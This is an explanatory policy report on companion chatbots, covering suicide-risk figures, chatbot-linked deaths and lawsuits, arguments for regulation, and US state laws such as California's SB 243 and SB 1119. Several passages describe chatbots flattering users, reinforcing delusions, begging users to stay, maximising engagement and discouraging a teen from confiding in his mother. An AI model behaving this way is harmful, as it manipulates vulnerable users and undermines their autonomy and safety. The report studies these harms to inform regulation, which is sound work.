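OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users each week have conversations with explicit signs that they may be planning or intending suicide. The share of messages with explicit or implicit signs is lower, at 0.05%. The 0.15% figure is OpenAI's most quoted, and people often misstate what it measures. Fraser and colleagues, for example, describe it as the share of interactions that involve suicidal thoughts or intent.

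The Decoder noted that ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, and 0.15% of them is 1.2 million people a week. The 0.07% who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania would be another 560,000, but the groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Researchers had counted 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so the 0.05% figure amounts to about 9 million messages a week. If ChatGPT grew to a billion weekly users and the rate stayed the same, the 1.2 million would become 1.5 million.

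The rate is uncertain because detectors for rare events produce many false alarms. If 1,000 of a million users are at risk, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 900 people correctly and 999 by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly one, since many of the same people probably appear week after week.

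The figure also doesn't show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal. About 5% of American adults seriously consider suicide each year, so a service this large would have many users in crisis even if it had no effect on anyone's mood. Its replies to them still matter, because if only 1% of those 1.2 million people received a harmful answer, that would be 12,000 people a week.

### What deaths and lawsuits can show

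Several people have died after long and intense exchanges with chatbots. Fraser and colleagues' examples include Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who used Character.AI; a Belgian father who used Chai; and Adam Raine, a teenager who used ChatGPT. They call these deaths "sentinel events", a medical term for incidents serious enough to justify an investigation even if they happen only once. They don't claim that such cases prove companion chatbots cause suicide in general.

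These cases can show how a conversation might do harm. Fraser and colleagues find recurring features: emotional intensity, a chatbot that presents itself as a person, replies that reinforce harmful or delusional beliefs, and no effective interruption or referral to human help. The steering trial offers some support for a link between the first three. When the researchers raised relationship-seeking from the lowest to the highest setting they tested, the model's average sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89%. Tuning a chatbot to be close to its users may therefore also make it more likely to agree with them, which is dangerous when a user is expressing despair.

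A lawsuit is weaker evidence than a controlled trial because each side chooses what to present. Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his mother. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could accurately describe parts of a months-long conversation, and neither shows what would have happened without the chatbot. A settlement wouldn't show this either, since a company may pay to avoid a court trial.

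These cases can't show how often such harm occurs. Coroners and doctors seldom record whether someone had been talking to a chatbot, so some deaths linked to chatbots probably go unnoticed. Cases in which a chatbot helped someone survive are even less likely to reach a court or a newspaper. In the Stanford study of 1,006 student users of Replika, 30 said Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These are self-reports from people who had kept using the app, but they are a reason not to assume that a crisis conversation with a companion always does harm.

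### Minors and people in crisis

None of the trials described here set out to study children or younger teenagers. Surveys show that many minors use chatbots, and tests with children's accounts show that some companions have sent them manipulative messages, but neither measures how children are affected afterwards. Fraser and colleagues worry that long exposure to artificial intimacy could impair young people's ability to form relationships. This is plausible because teenagers are still learning how to handle rejection and disagreement, but no study has yet followed children long enough to find out.

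Researchers have good reason not to assign a 13-year-old to a chatbot they suspect is harmful. They could more easily do what Zhao and colleagues did and ask teenagers who already use companions to stop for a few weeks, with their parents' consent. Even that would need care, because some teenagers publicly mourned their characters when Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors.

For people in crisis, there is better evidence about chatbots' replies than about their effects. Clinicians reviewing difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesirable answers from OpenAI's retrained model in October 2025 than from GPT-4o. In automated tests on more than 1,000 such conversations, the retrained model followed OpenAI's policy 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. OpenAI chose unusually hard cases, so failures should be rarer in everyday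 use than in these tests. Researchers would need to know what happened to users after the conversations to learn whether fewer came to harm as a result.

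## Should governments regulate this power at all?

The trials have not established how much harm companion chatbots do, so measured harm alone can't justify regulating how operators respond to people's feelings. Supporters' other arguments for regulation concern the relationship between a company and its users more than any particular injury.

Operators already have to obey ordinary law. Like any other company, they can face a fine or a lawsuit if they lie about their prices or sell a dangerous product. The dispute is about whether governments should add rules specifically for the power to control how companion chatbots respond.

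### What operators know and users don't

An operator can read its own system prompts, knows what its training rewarded and can compare how thousands of people behaved after two versions of a reply, while a user sees one conversation. The economist George Akerlof argued in 1970, using the example of used cars, that sellers have less reason to provide quality when buyers can't judge it. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, found that even companion apps' privacy policies omitted information that British and European law requires, such as a valid legal basis for using people's data.

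Users can tell from experience whether they enjoy a companion, but not how it would have treated them under a different response policy or whether the operator changed the policy last week.

The operator's superior knowledge is also the best reason to let it regulate itself. It can spot a problem first and fix it in days, as OpenAI did with its flattering update, whereas a legislature may take years to act, and by then the product may no longer exist. Fraser and colleagues accept that self-regulation is quick and draws on expertise legislators lack, but they object that nobody can enforce it. An operator can also drop a voluntary rule as fast as it adopted it, and its rivals don't have to follow the rule at all.

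In *Intimacy on Autopilot*, Branch (2025) answers the worry that regulation would harm innovation by pointing out that governments regulate cars, food and medicines without destroying those industries. The comparison is only partly helpful, because psychologists have no agreed test, like the crash test for cars, for how a machine should comfort someone.

The information gap is a stronger reason to require disclosure than to control replies. Telling users that they are talking to a machine is probably the least useful disclosure. *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions* (Frei and Sparzynski, 2025) notes that this knowledge can even increase trust and lead socially anxious people to reveal more. Information about operators' tests could be more useful, because researchers and regulators could use it to compare products. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams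 and Bouffard, 2026), a model law from three American advocacy groups, would require operators to assess the risks of emotional dependence and compulsive use and to publish information about the results every quarter.

### Who pays when things go wrong

If a man talks to his companion chatbot until four every morning, the operator keeps his subscription, while his wife does the school run alone and his doctor treats the exhaustion. Economists call costs that fall on outsiders negative externalities. Fraser and colleagues compare this one to pollution because the company gains from prolonged use and reliance while families and public institutions bear much of the cost, even if nobody at the company means any harm. Giving the user better information wouldn't solve this, because his wife never agreed to bear these costs.

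But outsiders can also benefit. A companion that calms someone at night may save a relative from losing sleep or prevent a hospital visit. The longest trials found average effects on health close to zero, so nobody yet knows whether outsiders lose more than they gain. Governments also rarely intervene when long working hours or obsessive hobbies burden families.

People may therefore be more afraid than the evidence warrants. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a free-speech paper for the think tank TechFreedom, describes the alarm over AI as the latest in a long line of panics about new communications technologies. Such panics do recur, but the pattern is a poor guide to whether any one fear is justified. Voinea and colleagues recount that after Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, people reported more suicides among young men, and researchers later named the "Werther effect"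 after the novel. People had some reason to worry about the book, yet few today would want a government to have suppressed it.

When the evidence is this uncertain, rules that impose little burden and are easy to reverse make more sense than bans. Requiring operators to report serious incidents would take away nothing users value and would help settle the argument. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) similarly concludes that the science is still developing, but that extreme harm to some users and the need for independent evidence justify legislation now. Waiting could also make regulation harder. Fraser and colleagues argue that governments can still influence how the business develops because companion chatbots, unlike social media, are not yet entrenched.

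### Why competition may not protect users

Someone attached to a companion chatbot can't switch to another as easily as a coffee drinker can change brands, because leaving means losing something they would mourn, and no rival sells the same personality. The operator can therefore raise the price, weaken privacy terms or make the companion pushier without losing its most devoted customers.

Competition for new users, who have no attachment yet, restrains operators less than one might expect. Newcomers judge a companion by their first few conversations, and in the steering trial, people liked warmth most at the start. Competing for them may therefore reward the traits that later make it painful to leave. Existing users can complain instead of leaving, as GPT-4o's subscribers did, but their protest won them only six more months of access.

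One could reply that leaving is hard because the companion is worth having. People with good friends find it hard to move to another city, and we don't call that a market failure. A regulator that made companions colder to reduce attachment would also take away some of what lonely users value. The loss would be greatest for people with the fewest alternatives, such as those who can't leave home. Teo and colleagues suggest that the benefits and harms of humanlike chatbots probably increase together, in which case no level of warmth would keep all the benefits and remove the harms. Frei and Sparzynski favour regulation but regard blanket bans as a last resort, because bans would remove every potential benefit.

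This is a strong objection to legal limits on warmth, but a much weaker one to rules that make it easier for users to leave, such as requiring advance notice of changes or giving users a right to export their chats, because such rules don't make the companion colder.

### Is manipulation wrong if nobody is worse off?

Some philosophers think manipulation wrongs people even when it does them no measurable harm. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly steering someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. Persuasion offers people reasons they can weigh, and coercion removes their acceptable options, but both work openly. A manipulated person doesn't know what influenced them. They may pursue a goal they never chose or act for reasons they would not endorse, and either way they lose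 some of their autonomy, the ability to make their own decisions.

According to this theory, the harm lies in how the person came to decide, so a good outcome does not cancel it. If a companion secretly used a woman's fear of abandonment to get her to exercise, she would be fitter but would misunderstand why she exercises. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his own apartment even if a decorator would do it better. They accept that manipulation may sometimes be justified, for instance to save a life, but maintain that it always does some harm.

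The theory would clearly condemn an operator that recorded when a user's mother died and quietly timed an upgrade offer for the anniversary. It applies less well to a chatbot that says "Please don't leave, I need you!" when a user says goodbye, because that influence is hardly hidden. Susser and colleagues say that, strictly speaking, open guilt-tripping does not succeed as manipulation.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, takes such cases as evidence that the definition is wrong. An estate agent who bakes cookies to make a house smell homely manipulates buyers even if they know why the agent did it. Defining manipulation as hidden also puts the burden on victims to get better at spotting it.

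Klenk proposes a different test, based on indifference. An influence is manipulative if someone chooses it because it works and not in order to show the other person reasons, even if nobody intends a trick. If an operator's software tries two goodbye messages and automatically keeps whichever holds users longer, the operator is manipulating them, because the operator doesn't care how the message works. The system that Chai's researchers trained to maximise engagement would probably meet this test.

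A legal test that covered any chatbot reply that influences people without giving them reasons would also cover much ordinary comfort. "I'm here, take your time" soothes people in this way, and they are glad of it. A workable test would need a further condition, for example that the operator chose the reply for its own benefit and against the user's stated wishes.

Klenk also points out that the same words can be manipulative in one conversation and innocent in another. "You promised to give it to me!" may be a guilt trip or a fair complaint. A regulator therefore couldn't rely on a list of forbidden phrases. It would have to examine what the operator rewarded in training to find out why the system produces such phrases.

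*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that manipulation becomes a legal wrong only when someone can prove harm beyond a social or institutional wrong. For example, parents can legally manipulate their children into eating vegetables. Consumer law is sometimes less demanding. American regulators can stop a deceptive advertisement without proving that any particular buyer lost money, and they could treat a chatbot's false "I'll be all alone without you" in a similar way if it was used to sell a subscription.

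If regulators could act without showing harm, though, they would have to judge which feelings a companion may arouse. A government that can dictate emotional tone has the same power it set out to limit. It could require every companion to soothe citizens who are angry about a new tax, or to discourage users from leaving a marriage. A user who dislikes how Replika responds can switch to Nomi, but would find it harder to avoid a government rule that covers both.

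This risk is plausible even under well-meant proposals. The bill by Winters and colleagues would typically let a state's attorney general, who is an elected politician in most American states, write rules about which features create an unreasonable risk that minors become emotionally dependent. Free-speech law would restrain some of this rulemaking. Legislators can reduce the danger further by regulating what operators do, such as rewarding a model for ignoring users' goodbyes, rather than the feelings a character may express.

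### Profiting from reliance

According to Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, Replika's website introduces "The AI companion who cares" and promises that it is "Always on your side". A company that invites people to rely on its product, and earns money when they do, arguably owes them something in return. Fraser and colleagues find this principle in many areas of law, including employment and consumer law: powerful parties acquire obligations when they benefit from the reliance of less powerful ones.

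Family law offers another model. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* (2026) summarises the work of Clare Huntington, a law professor at Columbia, who argues that attachment itself makes users vulnerable. Governments already intervene in human relationships to deal with abuse, neglect and imbalances of power, and Huntington thinks legislators can adapt that approach to companion chatbots.

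Adults may choose artificial company knowing what it is. Voinea and colleagues compare chatbot users to readers of fiction, who feel real emotion through make-believe without believing anything false. A reader who cries over a novel has no claim against the novelist. Teo and colleagues add that people can exercise their autonomy by seeking connection this way. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that "dependency" is a contested word, since people don't usually apply it to comparable bonds between humans.

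Voinea and colleagues do not excuse operators, however. A novelist loses control of a book once it is published, but an operator can keep changing its chatbot and watch how users respond, so it bears some responsibility for harm it could broadly foresee. An adult's choice of companion is a good reason for the state not to forbid it, but that choice isn't consent to everything the operator does later. For example, a woman who picks a jealous vampire as her companion has chosen his jealousy, but she hasn't agreed to let the operator make him more jealous whenever her subscription is about to expire.

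### A duty of care

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to others. Fraser and colleagues want operators of companion chatbots to have an open-ended duty of care as well as rules for known dangers, because they think such rules don't address the imbalance of power. The duty would also require operators to act in users' best interests, which brings it close to a duty of loyalty.

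The advantage of a general duty is clearest when a problem is new. Say an operator's records show that widowed users sleep less after their companion mentions feeling lonely at night. A law that requires only suicide protocols and age checks would not cover this. Under a general duty, the operator would have to consider what harm it could foresee and what a reasonable company would do about it. It could be liable if it did nothing.

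Courts might create something similar without a new statute. Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero, another scholar whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, proposes that judges apply product liability to AI software. Harmed users could then sue over a defective design or a failure to warn. Such claims usually require an injury, so they would do little about manipulation that causes no measurable damage.

Critics say a general duty is too vague to follow. Even the clinicians who assessed ChatGPT's replies to people in distress often disagreed about which were acceptable, so an operator could hardly predict how a court would judge its replies. The operator might protect itself by answering every sad message with a hotline number and closing the chat, which would be worse for most users.

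Fraser and colleagues expect operators to demand precise rules, citing Britain, where the government first planned a broad duty of care for online platforms. The final law was in effect a set of fairly specific rules, and companies that follow them gain protection from liability. To avoid the same outcome, Fraser and colleagues want regulators and industry to write guidance together and keep revising it, but they don't want following the guidance to be enough for a company to escape liability. That keeps the duty flexible but gives up some of the certainty that guidance should provide. A compromise would be to treat compliance as strong evidence of reasonable care, which an injured user could rebut by showing that the operator knew of a danger the guidance had missed.

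### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty is stricter, because the operator would have to act in the user's interest and could not use the relationship against them. The law already imposes such duties on fiduciaries, such as lawyers and trustees, whom others have to trust. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, extended the idea to internet companies, which he calls "information fiduciaries". He explained on his blog, Balkinization (2014), that a lawyer may not exploit a client's secrets for gain, although a stranger who learned the same secrets might be free to. Online companies also hold people's secrets, but without a fiduciary duty the law treats these companies as strangers.

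Balkin was thinking mainly of data. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), Marks argues that the idea suits companions better than social media. Users do not entrust a platform such as Facebook with a defined purpose, but an AI sold as a companion or therapist cultivates that kind of trust. The duty would depend on how the operator markets and designs the chatbot, how the chatbot presents itself and how users rely on it. It would forbid self-dealing, kickbacks and the exploitation of emotional reliance. Marks believes courts could start applying it now.

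Not everyone uses the term so precisely. Frei and Sparzynski include detecting emergencies and preventing harmful dependence under loyalty, so their version overlaps with a duty of care. The table shows how the two duties, narrowly defined, would probably apply to some practices operators might adopt.

| What the operator does | Duty of care | Duty of loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a companion to beg users to stay, with no measurable harm | Probably no breach | Probably a breach |
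| Takes money to have a companion recommend a harmless tea | Probably no breach | A breach, unless perhaps the user knew and agreed |
| Fails to test a crisis filter, which then misses a suicidal message | Probably a breach | No breach unless it put its own interests first |
| Withdraws a companion overnight to save money | A breach if it could foresee serious harm and reasonably prevent it | Possibly a breach |

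Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen made the best-known case against information fiduciaries. In *Symposium*, a summary of their critique, they argue that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, so a second duty to users would divide their loyalties. Their example was Facebook, which earns money from advertisers and has little reason to put users first. They also fear that the idea would distract lawmakers from the business model and market dominance that cause many of the harms.

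Tuch replies in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that directors have no right to break the law for profit. If the law gave the company a duty to its users, the directors would have to ensure it complied, even at shareholders' expense. Financial firms already operate under similar duties.

Tuch's legal argument is stronger, since a duty to users would bind directors just as a pollution limit does. But Khan and Pozen are right that incentives matter, and a company that profits from attachment would have a strong incentive to interpret its duty narrowly. This conflict of interest is milder for a companion app funded by subscriptions than for one funded by advertising, because its users are its customers. It still exists, though, because dependent subscribers keep paying as reliably as satisfied ones.

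Tuch concedes that supporters need to be more specific about what the duty would require. The hardest part is deciding what is in a user's interest. If she wants to keep talking at three in the morning, continuing would be loyal to her wishes but perhaps not to her health. Letting the operator choose would give it more power over her, when the duty is meant to limit that power. A narrower duty not to use the relationship against her avoids most of this problem, because an operator can stop its chatbot from begging her to stay without deciding what is good for her.

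### Children, or anyone at a bad moment

Laws usually protect vulnerable people by naming a group, and children are the obvious one. The law already restricts what children can consent to, so the objection that people may choose their own company is much weaker for them. *Model Legislation*, from the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a conservative American think tank, proposes keeping AI companions away from children entirely, because parents can't find and block every route to them. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025), at Cambridge, would instead hold a chatbot that interacts emotionally with children to the same duty of care as a human caregiver.

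In *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*, a forum in Issues in Science and Technology, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain and a colleague argue that blocking access, even for children, creates its own harm. They would instead have minors choose a role for the chatbot, such as tutor or companion, which would stay fixed for that conversation. Operators could switch off the companion role for users below a certain age.

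A fixed group is easy to write into law, but it leaves out a lot of people. Another contributor to the forum points to older adults with dementia, who may be unable to understand that a companion is a machine and so can't give informed consent. Supporters of situational vulnerability argue that anyone can become easy to exploit in some circumstances, even a confident 45-year-old after a sudden bereavement. Teo and colleagues describe "emergent vulnerabilities", which develop through the conversations themselves, so no check at sign-up could detect them.

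Treating everyone as potentially vulnerable is more accurate, but harder to turn into law. A government could use it to justify treating every adult as a patient. Operators would also have to monitor users' feelings to notice a bad moment, and could use the same information to exploit it. Winters and colleagues address this second problem by regulating what the information is used for. Their bill restricts "emotional profiling" but exempts processing for users' safety, so an operator could note that someone seemed suicidal in order to help, but could not use a profile of their grief to time a sale. For some practices, a simpler solution is to forbid them for everyone. A ban on training companions to beg, for example, would protect a widow without anyone needing to know that she was widowed.

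The five arguments for regulation apply to adults as well as children, since adults also lack information, burden their families, get attached, fall for manipulation and rely on companies' promises. Two further arguments, from immaturity and from the limits of parental supervision, apply only to children. For most adults, therefore, the case is strongest for limits on how operators behave, while for children it may extend to whether they can have a companion at all.

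The model bill by Winters and colleagues makes a similar distinction. For users of any age, it would restrict emotional profiling, forbid operators to use chats to target advertising and require an hourly reminder that the chatbot isn't human. It would also require operators to disable features that create an unreasonable risk of emotional dependence, but only for minors. EPIC (2026), one of the groups behind the model bill, welcomed a federal version that two members of Congress sponsored in July 2026. Many of the state bills listed in Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* protect only minors.

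Extending the rule on emotional dependence to adults would require a better definition. The bill counts people as dependent if they rely on a chatbot as a primary source of emotional support, and treats distress at the prospect of losing it as a sign of dependence. That would probably include many of the people who petitioned to save GPT-4o, and a housebound widower whose chatbot helps him cope in the evenings. A fair test for adults would also have to consider whether the reliance harms them.

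## What do American laws require of operators?

Most American laws on companion chatbots let operators decide how a chatbot replies emotionally and regulate only what surrounds the reply, such as reminders that the user is talking to a machine. The main exception so far is the reply to someone who mentions suicide. In 2027, several states will also begin to restrict how companions may express affection or encourage reliance, but almost entirely for minors.

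### New York and California

Article 47 of New York's business law took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. The table compares the main duties they impose, based on the legal texts in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025).

| | New York, Article 47 | California, SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | For everyone, at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and every three hours | For adults, only if a reasonable person would be misled; for known minors, always |
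| Crisis protocol | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal messages and refer the user to help | A published protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content and refer the user to help |
| Extra rules for known minors | None | A reminder every three hours to take a break; measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions |
| Reporting | None | Yearly, from July 2027 |
| Enforcement | Attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

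New York's notice need only state that the user isn't communicating with a human. The enacted text doesn't require the notice to state that the program can't feel human emotions, although the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025) describes it as doing so. A companion can therefore display the notice and then tell the user how much it missed them. In California, an app that openly sells an AI girlfriend may never have to show an adult any notice.

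The repeated reminders will probably reach few people. In the month-long trial that OpenAI ran with MIT, even the heaviest user used ChatGPT for an average of 28 minutes a day, far less than three hours.

Crisis protocols come closer to regulating emotional content, because they affect what someone in despair reads. But neither law controls the rest of the reply, so a chatbot could give the number of a crisis line and then tell the user that nobody else understands them so well. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) also points out that operators may have to analyse and keep sensitive conversations to detect suicidal messages, which could conflict with their duties under privacy law.

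Neither law restricts flattery, jealousy or pleas to stay, even when the user is a child. An operator whose chatbot answers every goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" can comply with both laws.

### Is ChatGPT covered?

Far more people use ChatGPT than any dedicated companion app, so how many people these laws affect depends largely on whether they apply to it. California's law probably does, but New York's may not.

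The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Because a system must do all three to meet the definition, an operator could in principle avoid the law by training its companion to ask about emotions only after the user raises the subject.

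New York also exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed for" improving efficiency or providing research or technical assistance. OpenAI could reasonably argue that ChatGPT is such a system. The exemption depends on what the company designed and marketed the system for, so it wouldn't matter much how many people use ChatGPT for companionship.

Whether California's law covers a chatbot depends on what the chatbot can do and how people use it. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts a bot "used only for" purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. That exemption would be hard to apply to ChatGPT, because many people also use it for comfort.

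OpenAI could reply that "used" refers to what a company offers its product for, not to everything customers do with it. But California legislators plainly had ChatGPT in mind when they wrote a second law in 2026. They kept the same definition and named the law after Adam Raine, the teenager who died after long conversations with ChatGPT.

Before SB 243 passed, the law firm Crowell's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warned that plaintiffs might use the bill's broad definition against many ordinary website assistants. New York's approach spares those assistants, but a company's marketing can affect whether the law applies, even if thousands of customers have fallen in love with the product.

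### What California removed from SB 243

Early versions of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from encouraging more use or rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do to keep people playing. Legislators dropped this requirement before passage, and the enacted law does not limit reward schedules.

California legislators also dropped independent audits from the bill. In July 2025 it still required regular audits with a public summary of the results, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That version would also have made operators report how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide. The final law instead requires operators to report their protocols and how often they referred users to crisis services. A high number of referrals could mean that many users were in danger or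 that the detector raised many false alarms, so it reveals less about the chatbot's own behaviour than the deleted figure would have.

### Twelve state laws compared

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by 1 September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

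| Duty | States | Stricter versions | Does it touch emotional content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users they are talking to AI | All twelve | Washington: operators must prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human to any user | Barely |
| Detect suicidal messages and refer users to help | All twelve | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon: further steps when signs are repeated or severe | Yes, but only in a crisis |
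| Protect minors, for example from sexual content and emotional manipulation | All but New York and Rhode Island | Connecticut: no companion for minors if it foreseeably "is capable of" certain harms | Often |
| Prevent chatbots from posing as mental health professionals | Several | Colorado: also dietitians and lawyers, among others | Only claims of expertise |
| Estimate users' ages | Colorado and Georgia | Colorado's duty is the broader of the two | No |

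The laws in five of the states (Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. This definition avoids some of the argument about what counts as a companion, and ChatGPT would be hard to exclude from it.

The protections for minors vary, but they commonly include measures against points or rewards that prolong use, an idea that California dropped. They also tend to address emotional dependence, for instance by requiring measures against chatbots discouraging children from seeking an adult's help. Most of these protections apply only if the operator knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor.

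Connecticut bars operators from offering a companion to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" specified harmful interactions. Its list of these interactions is longer than other states' and includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions. Most of the other laws instead require reasonable measures to prevent bad replies, so an operator that trained and tested its chatbot carefully could comply even if the chatbot occasionally gave one.

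A language model can produce almost any sentence if a user tries hard enough. A strict court could therefore find nearly every companion "capable of" a forbidden reply, and the rule would amount to a ban for minors. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised this problem when he vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025. The bill would have barred companions for minors unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or other dangerous behaviour. Newsom warned that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban", according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Courts in Connecticut could avoid that result by giving weight to the words "reasonably foreseeable" and excusing replies that only a determined user could extract.

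Colorado requires operators to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate users' ages. That phrase is vague, and rules from the attorney general, who enforces the law, could make it easier to follow. The attorney general published draft rules on 11 August 2026, and Tobey and colleagues expect that they may shape how the state enforces the law.

### California's second law

California went much further in regulating emotional content with SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* reports that the bill passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4. Even OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026).

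From July 2027, an operator that lets people under 18 use a companion must take "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen kinds of output. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the full list. Six items cover subjects such as self-harm, medical diagnosis, obscene material and advertising. The other eight concern the relationship between the child and the chatbot, and the table gives an invented example of each.

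| What operators must take reasonable measures to prevent | A reply this would probably cover |
|---|---|
| Discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often | "You're leaving already?" |
| Claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion | "I was so lonely without you." |
| Asking for spending as necessary to maintain the relationship | "If you don't upgrade, we'll drift apart." |
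| Expressing or simulating romantic interest | "I think I'm in love with you." |
| Claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship | "Nobody gets you the way I do." |
| Encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support | "Whenever you're sad, come to me first." |
| Praise or flattery out of proportion to the context | "That's the best poem anyone has ever written." |
| Discouraging the child from telling a suitable adult about health or safety concerns | "Let's not tell your mum about this." |

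An operator breaks the law if it fails to take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from, for example, telling a child that it was lonely. One such reply doesn't by itself break the law, and courts will have to decide how much training, testing and filtering is enough. They may also have to decide how literally to read the list. The rule on emotion could cover a pirate character who says he misses the sea, although legislators weren't worried about replies like that. In 2026, New York's legislators took up their own ban on unsafe companion features for minors.

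Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue only if the child suffered actual harm, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. If a companion begs a child to stay for five more minutes, the operator might therefore face a penalty even though the family has no claim.

SB 1119 also limits children by default to one hour of chat at a time and two hours a day, with notifications and long-term memory switched off. Only a parent can change these settings. The memory rule doesn't mention feelings, but it may affect them as much as any item in the table, because a companion that has forgotten yesterday's conversation can't easily claim a special bond.

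If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The text lets the operator choose between these, at least until it knows that a child has seriously self-harmed or died because of the conversations, although Lecher describes an alert to parents as compulsory.

SB 1119 gives adults no emotional protections of their own, but it could still change their companions. Operators normally learn a user's age bracket from the device's operating system or app store. An operator that doesn't determine users' ages must give everyone the children's protections, so an adult's companion might stop saying "I love you". An operator can avoid most of the law by excluding minors altogether, much as Character.AI excluded them from open-ended chat.

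The change from one law to the other may leave a gap. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's rules for known minors with no delayed start. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, six months before the new protections begin. Unless legislators fix this, operators in California will have no duty under either law in the first half of 2027 to remind children to take a break. The crisis protocol will still apply to all users.

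### Risk assessments and audits

Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion that children can use, an operator will have to assess the risks to them. It must summarise its tests for each kind of harm covered by the law, describe its methods and document what it did to reduce the risks. The harms include severe psychological or emotional harm that the operator could reasonably foresee, a category that probably excludes mild dependence.

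An update counts as substantial if it "materially changes" the chatbot's functionality or performance; the definition doesn't mention personality. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT more flattering, to be subtle, so under this rule it might have released the update without a new assessment.

Earlier drafts (CalMatters, 2026) would have required operators to ensure that a companion posed no unreasonable risk of harm to a minor, which is close to a duty of care. The enacted version has no such general duty, but it still requires operators to reasonably reduce any risk to children that their own assessment identifies. This requirement covers some harms missing from the list of fourteen, but it also gives operators a reason not to look for them thoroughly.

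To check this work, an outside auditor will examine how the operator tested its safeguards and whether it adopted and followed policies that comply with the law. Neither the auditor nor the operator may have a financial interest in the other. This is better than trusting the operator's own account, but the audit mainly covers procedures. The auditor doesn't have to measure whether children who use the companion become lonelier or more dependent.

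The audits will also take years to begin. The first are due by 1 January 2029, or before release for companions that come out after that date. Audits are then required every two years, whereas an earlier version of the bill would have required them annually (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026). Operators also need an additional audit before making a substantial change that increases the risk to children. Those with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032, so until then the requirements will probably cover companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta but not most dedicated companion apps.

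The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. The attorney general will receive a fuller summary and can obtain the whole report "for cause", but must keep it confidential. Withholding the details protects trade secrets and children's privacy, but it will also make it hard for parents and independent researchers to compare how two operators' companions treat a lonely 14-year-old.

### Federal inquiries and bills

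The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law nationally, opened an inquiry into chatbots used as companions on 11 September 2025. It sent orders to Alphabet, Character.AI's parent company, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) explains that such orders let the agency study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law.

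The FTC asked how the companies make money from user engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release, according to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots*. The answers could reveal much of what outsiders can't see about response policies, such as whether a company tests which replies keep teenagers talking.

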